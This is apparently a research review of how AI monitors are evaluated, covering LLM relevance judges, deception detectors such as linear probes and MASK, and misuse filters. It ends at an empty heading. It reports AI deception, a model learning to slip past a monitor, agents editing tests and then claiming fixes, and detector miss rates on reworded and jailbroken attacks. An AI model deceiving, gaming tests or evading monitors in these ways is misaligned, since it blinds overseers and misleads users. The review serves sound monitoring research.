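In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight re-rankers (models that reorder the results of an initial search) from three families as labellers. On the TREC queries from 2019, labels from one of them, RankLLaMA-7B, ranked the submitted runs much as the assessors' labels did, with a tau of 0.89 on one standard measure. But its agreement with the assessors on individual passages was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40.

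Each of the eight judges tended to score itself and its own model family highest among the eight re-rankers. RankLLaMA-7B and the larger RankLLaMA-13B each ranked itself first and the other second. The two were almost level by the assessors' labels for 2019, at 0.457 and 0.451, so a small bias in a judge's scores can decide which one ranks higher.

### When the judge and the ranker are relatives

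In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether the bias extends to systems that merely resemble the judge. Versions of Google's Gemini judged seven rankers built on language models. They also judged an artificial ranker that sorted the same search results by the human assessors' grades, which made its ranking the best possible by those grades.

On the 2020 queries, the artificial ranker had an NDCG of 0.871 under human labels, and the best language-model ranker had 0.718. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was the judge, all seven language-model rankers beat the artificial one. The ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from third of the seven to first, scoring 0.937 against 0.828 for the artificial ranker. The other six were built on different models, so using different models for the judge and the ranker is not enough to remove the bias.

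The experiment shows that language models can agree with one another on judgments of relevance that the assessors do not share. It doesn't prove that the assessors were right and Gemini wrong in every case, because the artificial ranker was perfect only by the labels from which Balog and colleagues built it. A second group of assessors would probably have marked it down too.

The style of the text does not seem to have been the cause. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in a sample of 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rewritten passages, if anything, slightly lower grades than the originals. If that holds more generally, paraphrasing the documents would not fix the circularity in a search evaluation.

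### Judges that score their own answers

Outside search, researchers have asked whether language models prefer their own answers, a tendency called self-preference. Raw scores can mislead, because a strong model may rate its own answers highly simply because they are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten recent models gave to their own work and to the work of others. Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences.

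Weak judgement can also look like self-preference. A model that cannot solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer because it cannot recognise any wrong answer to that problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge picks its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites an earlier study that adjusted for answer quality and still found a bias towards the judge's own model family.

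### Preference leakage

Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a student model trained on data from the judge or a related model. This is closer to the case of a monitor trained on one model's labels. In the main experiment of *Preference Leakage*, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then compared the students in pairs and judged which one gave better answers.

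For each student, let W be its win rate when its own teacher judges, and let A be the average of W and its win rate when the other student's teacher judges. The preference leakage score is the mean of (W − A)/A over the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other's teacher judges, A is 50% and the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score averaged 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with the larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B.

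The near-zero result means that GPT-4o and Llama hardly differed in how they judged the two students. Two judges with the same bias would also score zero, and this experiment had no human labels to show whether either judge was right. Getting the same result after replacing GPT-4o with Llama is therefore only weak evidence against circularity.

The effect was weaker when the judge and the teacher were more distantly related. In the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini, replacing the judges with other models from the same series reduced the score from 23.6% to 8.9%, and using models from older series reduced it to 2.8%. The training method also affected the score, which was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and did not write them. This result is probably the better guide to a monitor that learns from a model's labels, though a monitor outputs verdicts and not prose.

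Judges did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, when asked to recognise answers from their own student models. But a small classifier told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the students had learned recognisable patterns. In a separate test with human verdicts, a correction based on held-out examples cut the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while asking the judge to be fair did not help.

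### From search systems to monitors

The results from search systems are a good reason to distrust comparisons between monitors when one of them shares a source with the labels. For example, McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on GPT-4o's labels, but the Llama monitors they compared it with had not learned from those labels. A hand check that finds most labels correct does not show that such a comparison is fair, because the remaining errors may all favour one monitor.

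The labelling model's errors also limit how well an accurate monitor can score. A new monitor that catches harm the labelling model overlooks can score worse than an older monitor that misses that harm.

The sizes of these effects do not transfer to AI monitoring. In the TREC pools, assessors gave a quarter of the passages one of the top two grades, whereas harmful transcripts may be one in thousands. Search researchers also mostly need to know which system is better, so it matters little to them if every score is inflated equally. A company deciding whether to rely on a single monitor needs to know that monitor's actual recall, and an inflated figure could lead it to deploy a monitor that misses most harmful transcripts.

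The two fields also differ in how much their labels depend on human judgement. Relevance depends on what a searcher finds useful, but whether an agent deleted a database is a question of fact that developers may be able to check in a server log. For some kinds of harm, monitor developers can therefore get better labels than search researchers.

Pooling can leave relevant items unlabeled, however. Meng and colleagues found that assessors had judged only about three-quarters of the top ten passages that one re-ranker family, Rank1, returned for the 2021 queries. They think Rank1 probably scored low because it returned relevant passages that nobody had graded. If a company's reviewers label only the transcripts that its current monitor flags, the pool comes from one system, and the labels contain none of the harm that the monitor misses.

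## Deception detectors tested on scenarios written to contain deception

An assessor can tell whether a passage answers a query by reading it, but can't tell whether a model's reply is deceptive that way, because deception depends on whether the model believed what it said. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A chatbot that names the wrong capital of Honduras may be ignorant, joking, following instructions or lying, and its words can be the same in all four cases.

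Researchers who test deception detectors usually write the deception into a scenario. In one popular scenario, a language model plays a trading bot and receives an insider tip, which company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and researchers label a denial as deceptive. They infer from the story, without observing what the model believed or intended, that it knew about the tip because the tip was in the prompt, and that it meant to mislead because the question came from its boss.

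### What MASK checks and what it assumes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) goes further than most by checking the model's beliefs. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition (for instance, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%), the true answer, a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false, and neutral questions about the proposition. The team asks the model neutrally three times, and for yes-no propositions adds two indirect questions to see whether its answers are consistent. A language model extracts each answer, and a program counts a lie when the answer under pressure contradicts a consistent neutral answer. On a sample of 150 examples, these verdicts matched those based on manual labels 86.4% of the time.

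The method assumes that the model still believes its neutral answer when it is under pressure. It also assumes that the model intends to mislead. Ren and colleagues write that they built this intent into the examples and do not check for it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes in its summary of the benchmark that one of the six prompt types has no belief check either, because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

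These assumptions matter less for MASK's original purpose, which was to compare how often different models lie (63% of the time for Grok 2 and 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They matter more when researchers use the individual labels to score a detector, as some have done. Smith and colleagues compared MASK's labels with the verdicts of a language model that read the full transcripts, and found low agreement. In one example, church staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks the church's AI assistant whether they do. The assistant says yes, but invents reassuring details. MASK labels this "honest" because it checks only what the assistant says about whether the staff know. If the language model's verdicts were used as the labels instead, a language-model monitor of the same kind would score 100% by definition, as Smith and colleagues point out.

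### A probe trained on instructions to be dishonest

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. Chughtai later co-wrote the critique with Smith and Nanda. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, describes the paired examples used to train the main version of the probe. Both halves of a pair contain the same true scientific statement, which follows an instruction to be honest in one half and dishonest in the other. Goldowsky-Dill's team recorded the model's activations over all but the end of the statement and trained a linear classifier to tell the two halves apart. The probe scores a new reply by averaging its scores for the individual tokens.

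The researchers supplied true statements for both halves of this training data, so the model never lies in it. The label "deceptive" means only that an instruction asked for dishonesty, and a probe could therefore learn to recognise the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this with other probes by inserting replies that made no claims. The probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

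In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the probe's reported recall as at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. They could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold should be set so that 1% of harmless replies have an average score above it. The code instead pooled the scores of all the individual tokens and used their 99th percentile. When the threshold was set using each reply's average score, recall was 73.2%. The drop in recall means that the corrected threshold was higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies.

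Von Klinski and colleagues then tested whether the probe responds to lies or to the instructions that usually accompany them. They asked Llama-3.3-70B factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first tested the probe on each answer with the prompt that had produced it, then with both answers placed after the role's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. Another test used questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, and paired a wrong answer in brackets with a right answer without them.

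| Probe (AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B) | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, opposing instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

One could dispute the second column because von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's view as a lie, even if the model makes it in character. A critic might call the flat-earther sincere and the inserted true answer the lie. But reversing the labels would only raise the main probe's AUROC from 0.438 to 0.562. The bracket test result is harder to blame on the labels, because the probe usually rated the correct sum as the more deceptive answer.

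The perfect score in the bottom row also calls for some caution, because von Klinski and colleagues wrote both the tests and the training data for their own probe, which they designed to remove the confusions that the tests measure. They say the result should not be surprising. The role-play scores are more informative, since the probe's training data contained no role-play characters.

### Reflex or strategy

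Smith and colleagues give three reasons why the labels in a test set may be wrong, a problem that better training data would not solve. One is that a behaviour can mislead without being strategic. They borrow examples from animal research. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. If the dog carries on whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the likelier explanation.

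A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than planning to deceive. Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this concealment, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect the latter, because the training task was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell.

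Reflexes and strategies may have little in common inside the model, so a detector's score on a test full of reflexes could overstate or understate how well it detects real plans. Researchers can investigate whether a behaviour is a reflex or a strategy by changing what the model is told about its audience and seeing whether the behaviour adapts, but they have to do this separately for each behaviour they want to label.

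### Role-play

A different problem with the trading bot and many MASK prompts is that the model may treat them as fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions in which the agent snapped to attention with a mask of professional calm, then assured the President that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as a lie, but Gemini may have been writing a scene for a user who had asked for one. If so, it was not deceiving the user, just as an actor who speaks false lines is not deceiving the audience.

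Smith and colleagues showed several Google models prompts from MASK and asked whether the models were likely to encounter such prompts in deployment. As a control, they used prompts that real developers had written for their products. Every model except the small Gemma 3 27B rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than the control prompts.

The question might itself suggest that something is artificial, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a more neutral one about the most probable job of the person who would write the prompt. It very often guessed AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for the control prompts.

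Smith and colleagues concede that neither test shows that Gemini considers realism when nobody asks about it. The stage directions are better evidence in one way, because Gemini added them without being asked about realism.

A prompt can also read as an order to say something false. An early version of the Harm Pressure dataset included a multiple-choice question about viruses, with a note that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. The model could reply only with a letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter, which would look like deception if it knew the right one, but it then explained that it had done so on purpose. Smith and colleagues think it was trying to refuse within the required format, though they allow that a more capable model might have kept quiet and deceived the user. The dataset's creators have since revised it.

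The distinction between playing a deceiver and being one may not make sense for a language model. The helpful assistant is itself a character that developers trained the model to play, and the model may have no truer self behind it. Safety would then depend on whether the model drops the deceptive role when real people could be hurt, which is hard to test without putting people at risk.

### Prompts that change what the model believes

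MASK infers a model's belief from one context and assumes that the model still holds it in another. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that it was Alibaba's model Qwen. If Gemini then says that it is Qwen, the usual method labels the reply a lie, because Gemini calls itself Gemini in neutral conditions.

Smith and colleagues followed up with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" After a MASK prompt, Gemini almost always dropped its role and identified itself correctly. After the Qwen prompt, it kept saying that it was Qwen, and only strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak could change its answer. The models also rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the MASK prompts. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity,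 so its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

Gemini might only have been obeying its system prompt with unusual persistence. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because the effect disappeared when the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen". This is only a partial answer, because an instruction to stop role-playing clearly cancels an instruction to pretend but does not necessarily cancel a plain statement of who the model is. Developers also often give a model their own brand name, and a well-trained model should keep to it. Either explanation still undermines the label, because a detector that does not flag deception has not clearly made a mistake, whether Gemini believed the prompt or only obeyed it.

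### Labels taken from written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some include a statement that they intend to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such statements as good grounds for labelling a transcript deceptive. Problems arise when researchers also label a transcript honest because it contains no such statement.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and that 70 of those 100 include an admission of deception in the model's written reasoning. Labels based on the reasoning mark those 70 as deceptive and the other 930 as honest. One detector looks only for written admissions and flags exactly those 70. Another detects deception in general and flags 67 of the 70, 28 of the 30 deceptive transcripts without an admission, and no honest transcripts.

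| | Flags admissions only | Flags deception in general |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 70% | 95% |
| Measured recall | 70/70 = 100% | 67/70 = 96% |
| Measured false positive rate | 0% | 28/930 = 3% |

The better detector looks worse on both measures, and collecting more transcripts with the same kind of label would not fix this. Hidden deception may be rare today because models are still bad at carrying out complicated plans without writing them down. Smith and colleagues expect it to become more common as models reason more internally or learn that admissions get them caught.

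Cooney and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in practice. They trained 13 "model organisms", which are models given a particular fault so that researchers can study it. One kind believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The team kept only the transcripts in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They then compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deceptive replies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged. Chance is 0.5. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's method scored 0.52, down from 0.85 when models lied because a prompt told them to.

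Cooney and colleagues warn that their selection rule favoured the detector that read the reasoning, because every lie in the test had an admission for it to find. The probe did not have this advantage, so its drop is more informative. It also did poorly when the team prompted an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, which suggests that this kind of lie was hard for it to detect even without special training of the model. On the trained liars, its AUROC was still 0.75, so it could rank replies better than chance, but the threshold the team had set on ordinary chatbot answers no longer suited their replies.

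### Training known liars, or finding them in use

Researchers who train a model to lie still may not know whether its false statements are lies. Fine-tuning, a short course of further training on chosen examples, shapes what a model says but may leave its beliefs unchanged. A model that has learned to claim that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may be repeating a learned response. Smith and colleagues therefore see the same labelling problem here. Fine-tuning can even make the problem worse, because a model that has learned never to confess is harder to question about its beliefs.

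Beliefs with practical consequences are easier to check. Cooney and colleagues tested their models that hide a belief about the user's gender by asking them to translate sentences into French, where verb forms can depend on the speaker's gender. Averaged over the male and female versions, the models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the hidden belief in 60% of tests, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. An earlier model from other researchers, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so poor detector scores on those models may partly reflect bad labels.

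Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about agents in realistic work, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. An agent that edits a test to make it pass and then reports a fix leaves evidence of both the edit and the claim. However, real cases have more rival explanations than constructed ones, and many may be reflexes from training. Smith and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. More possible cases have appeared since then. Von Klinski and colleagues cite an August 2026 incident report from the AI Security Institute as a case of models socially engineering real people to advance their objectives.

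Another response is to train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises. Smith and colleagues object that, even if this worked, nobody could show it without some clear examples of strategic deception to test on. The evidence on simpler lies is also discouraging. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by only 0.032 with a single general probe, compared with 0.108 when they used the test results to choose the best probe for each type of deception. Choosing probes this way means that some of the larger gain must be luck, but further tests on synthetic data suggested that it was achievable when the type was known in advance.

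### Known falsehoods and Liars' Bench

The remaining option is to look for statements the model believes are false, rather than for intent. Every direct lie contains one, and such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues reply that their three problems recur in a new form: a model can learn to state falsehoods by reflex, a role-playing model states them constantly, and a prompt can still change what the model believes.

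For many plain factual statements, researchers can still measure whether a model believes them by asking in many ways and checking that its other answers and actions fit. They can tell whether Gemini thinks Paris is in France, for example, though it may be unclear whether it thinks it is Qwen. A detector limited to such statements would miss deception by omission or emphasis, but it could have trustworthy labels.

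Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests deception detectors on scenarios written to contain deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes four of its subsets. In one, a prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. Another uses models trained to keep the user's gender secret. The other two ask the model hazardous questions and label a reply deceptive if it contradicts the model's established belief or denies knowledge that the model has shown elsewhere.

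Moustafa and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on other examples and tested them on these subsets. The simplest kind, reading from an early layer of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, had an AUROC of 0.76 for false claims about identity, 0.64 for wrong answers to hazardous questions, 0.40 for the gender secret and 0.14 for denials of hazardous knowledge. An AUROC of 0.14 means that the probe gave an honest reply a higher deception score than a false denial about 86% of the time.

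When the team instead trained a probe on half of each subset and tested it on the other half, AUROC was 0.75 for the wrong answers and at least 0.94 for the other three subsets. The activations therefore contain information that separates the labels in each subset, but that information may not be about deception. On the last subset, for example, a probe that had only learned to recognise denials could also score well.

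### A contest with a hidden test set

Kretschmar's group, Cadenza Labs, ran a lie-detection contest in July 2026 with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research computing project. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, entered the contest and published a retrospective. The organisers supplied the suspect models, some of them fine-tuned to lie in different styles, and labelled a reply a lie when it contradicted what the model consistently said when it was not under pressure. Nineteen teams submitted detectors, which ran on the organisers' systems without internet access. In one track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect and consult a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other, it could also read the suspect's internals.

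Teams could see their scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. These are the mean AUROCs over three model families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' language-model judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' best probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, conversation only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with model internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organisers' own judge had nearly solved Iris before anyone entered, so a good score there meant little compared with one on Notus. A rival team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI on the last day, averaging about 0.95 across both sets on the conversation-only track and 0.97 on the other. Teams could submit every half hour, and EleutherAI had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week, so some of its final score may come from tuning to the validation sets. The organisers had planned for this and reserved a private test set to decide the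 final places.

EleutherAI's conversation-only detector works largely by fact-checking. A trusted model first answers the question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites that reply as a list of plain claims. It then judges twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped the second time. This works when a lie is also an error that the trusted model can recognise. EleutherAI doubts that it would work when the suspect knows more than the trusted model, or when the deception is in how the suspect weighs evidence.

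A control experiment by EleutherAI showed that a judge can score above chance without detecting any sign of lying. The researchers selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. They paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, but its wording could not reveal which. Three judge models nevertheless reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly predicted this even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too.

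That is a legitimate way to catch some lies, but it will miss lies about anything only the suspect knows, such as a hidden goal. A similar doubt applies to some probes. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified reports by agents running on Gemini. The probe reads the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes the transcript, so it cannot detect a belief of Gemini's that the transcript doesn't reveal. Its recall was 56.8% at a false positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

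EleutherAI also ran five of its probes on a wider set of 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset, but on at least one other it gave higher deception scores to honest replies than to deceptive ones. EleutherAI's final entry therefore used a single probe, and only when a transcript involved tools and contained no claims that the judge could check.

### What separate builders and testers cannot fix

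In a contest like this, the people who build a detector do not write the test, choose its labels or drop the hard cases, and a private test set limits what they can gain by tuning. This removes most sources of circularity. But the organisers gave the teams development data with labels based on the same definition of a lie, so a mistake in that definition would affect both the detectors and the test. EleutherAI gives an example from Liars' Bench in which a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then puts Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as deceptive, though no reader would be misled.

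Independent testers also have to establish what a model believes before they can label its reply. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection. Testers can therefore include only lies that existing methods can expose, so the test will leave out the best-hidden ones.

One way to avoid this is to label what a model did. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting of about 25 researchers, where one discussion group proposed and ranked some 30 possible tests. The group's favourite was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. The record shows whether the model carried out the task. Cooney and colleagues consider such labels sufficient if a detector only has to help catch bad behaviour, as with a monitor for scheming agents,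 but the labels would not be enough to support a claim that a model has no hidden goal.

The group also liked social deception games such as Liar's Poker. Smith and colleagues explain how a game can test a detector without a label for any single statement. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so if one of them receives the detector and starts to win more, the detector helps. But the detector might only have learned the game, not how to detect deception. In Werewolf, for example, some players are secretly werewolves, and knowing who they are makes it much easier to predict who is lying. Current models may also need private notes to lie well, and a detector would then have to beat the simpler method of reading the notes.

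Applying the detector to a model's answers under questioning also ranked highly, as did measuring whether the detector helps a judge reach the right conclusion in a debate. Transcripts of models that had simply been told to deceive ranked low because they were judged too easy or too unrealistic to be informative.

These rankings are the opinion of one discussion group, and nobody at the meeting tested the designs against each other. The participants as a whole agreed almost unanimously that a paper on deception detection must explain how it established the ground truth. Only 2 of 16 voted to require results against models trained to evade the detector, although the discussion group's favourite test includes such a model. Nine voted to drop the requirement, mostly because they saw it as a large research question of its own.

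## Misuse filters tested on real user traffic

A misuse filter is a monitor that looks for harmful requests to a model and often blocks them. It is easier to test than a deception detector, because a person can usually judge a request by reading it, without knowing what the model believes. Companies that run chatbots also record huge numbers of requests, so testers don't have to write their own. But nearly all of those requests are harmless, and they are unlabeled.

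### Recorded queries in ToxicChat

Until 2023, researchers mostly built and tested toxicity filters on social media posts. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such filters on a sample of queries that users had sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, during two weeks of spring 2023. The finished dataset has 10,166 queries, of which 7.1% are toxic.

Four of the researchers labelled the queries. The team first scored them with Perspective API, an existing toxicity filter, and counted the lowest-scoring ones as harmless without reading them. A trial suggested that this step would miss about 1 in 48 toxic queries. The annotators agreed on 96% of a trial set of 720 queries. If that figure is agreement between pairs of annotators, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.71.

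The existing filters did badly. OpenAI's moderation tool had a recall of 11.7%, and Perspective API had a recall of 2.7%. HateBERT, a language model for abusive language, reached 77.3%, but only 6.3% of its flags were correct. The labelling procedure favoured Perspective API, because any toxic query that Perspective scored very low was labelled harmless and could not count as a miss. Perspective still had the lowest recall of the four filters tested, so this bias cannot explain its poor result.

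Lin and colleagues then trained one small language model on several datasets in turn. After training on half of ToxicChat, it had a recall of 68.7% and a precision of 75.9% on the other half. After training on a mixture of six older datasets, its recall was 37.2% and its precision was 50.2%. Training on text similar to the test data helped, but part of the gain may have come from the labels, since the same four people labelled both halves.

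Later collections of recorded conversations are not always labelled by hand. *ShareChat* (2025) measured toxicity with two automated filters, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool, which gave substantially different rates. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two earlier collections. Without hand labels, it is impossible to tell whether users behaved better in the newest collection or the tool missed more toxic messages.

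### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers without user traffic often pool public datasets, some full of attacks and others full of harmless text, and split the pool at random into training and test examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how much this inflates a filter's measured performance. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts and trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to recognise malicious prompts, including jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) and instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

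With a random split, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one left out. The AUROC over all the held-out texts was 0.912. The AUROC of McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe had fallen by about as much from GPT-4o's messages to outside texts.

The random split is too easy because a probe can use a dataset's style to guess the label. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious or only harmless texts. One was a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, all harmless. A probe that learns to recognise Enron emails can label them harmless without learning anything about attacks. This also works on the test set, because a random split puts texts from every dataset in both the training and test sets. Fomin showed that the model's activations contain information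 about the source dataset by training a separate classifier to identify it from them, with up to 96.6% accuracy.

The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron test emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when Fomin held out the whole dataset from training. On another harmless dataset, the held-out false positive rate was 0.4%, so a filter's false positive rate on one kind of harmless text is a poor guide to its rate on another.

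Style does not explain the whole gap between performance on familiar and held-out datasets. Half the texts in one dataset are malicious, so recognising the source doesn't reveal the label, yet accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when it was held out of training. Its creators may have defined "malicious" differently from the creators of the other datasets, which would explain part of the drop. When Fomin disabled 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUROC barely changed, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close it.

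The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models. These figures may be slightly too small, because Fomin chose which layer to read partly by held-out accuracy. Fomin also warns that if the public datasets share methods, holding one out will understate the drop in real use.

### Training on one Google product and testing on another

A company with its own traffic can reserve all the traffic from one product for testing. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini.

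For ordinary harmless prompts, the team trained on random traffic from one Google product and used another product's traffic for validation and testing. The team set each probe's threshold using validation prompts unrelated to coding, but the test prompts were all about coding. This is a hard test because a request for help with an attack looks more like a coding question than like other harmless prompts, so a threshold that suits non-coding prompts could produce many false alarms on coding questions.

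The team set the threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data. It gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks, and 25 times the weight of the false positive rate on harmless questions about security. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and Google's wish not to disturb ordinary users.

The team also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best in validation. On average, this lowered the weighted error on the test data by about 0.8 percentage points compared with the median version. Judging by the published figures, picking the version that did best on the test data itself would have given an apparent improvement of about 2.1 points. Tuning on the test data can therefore make the improvement look about 1.3 points larger.

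Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team therefore trained its main probes only on short prompts and made long test prompts by surrounding short ones with code from public repositories. Of the 2,147 long attack prompts, 1,711 contained a request that also appeared in the training data. The team excluded these because they would have repeated training requests in longer form.

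### Error rates by type of data

The table shows the error rates of the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, and of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as the filter.

| Test set | Source of the text | Source of the label | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless (share flagged)** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | Recorded traffic | Assumed harmless | 0.7% | 0.3% |
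| Long coding prompts | Recorded prompts with added code | Assumed harmless | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | Chosen by security experts | Experts | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | Synthetic | Set by design | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks (share missed)** | | | | |
| Short attacks | Chosen by security experts | Experts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Short attacks with added code | Carried over | 3.0% | 6.1% |
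| Attack conversations | Synthetic | Set by design | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by known methods | Carried over | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Reworded attacks | Short attacks rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Carried over, then checked by a model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's weighted error over all these sets was 2.64%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the probe missed more than two-fifths of the reworded attacks. Its false positive rate also depends heavily on who is using the service. It would rarely flag ordinary questions from programmers, but it might flag one in 15 harmless questions from a security team.

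Some of the rates are based on few examples. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 149 security questions and 61 harmless security conversations. If those sizes are right, the 11.5% is 7 of 61 conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The set of ordinary coding prompts is far larger, at about 33,000.

Only the ordinary prompts came from recorded traffic. Experts or language models put together all the attacks, so the miss rates depend on what they counted as an attack. Security experts also chose and labelled short attacks for the training data, so kinds of attack that experts overlooked could be missing from both the probe's training data and the test.

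The constructed long prompts were still worth building, because a test on short prompts alone would not have revealed how often the probes miss long attacks. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones. An attention probe similar to McKenzie and colleagues' missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. The long harmless prompts were just as necessary, because one design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

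### Filters trained from written rules

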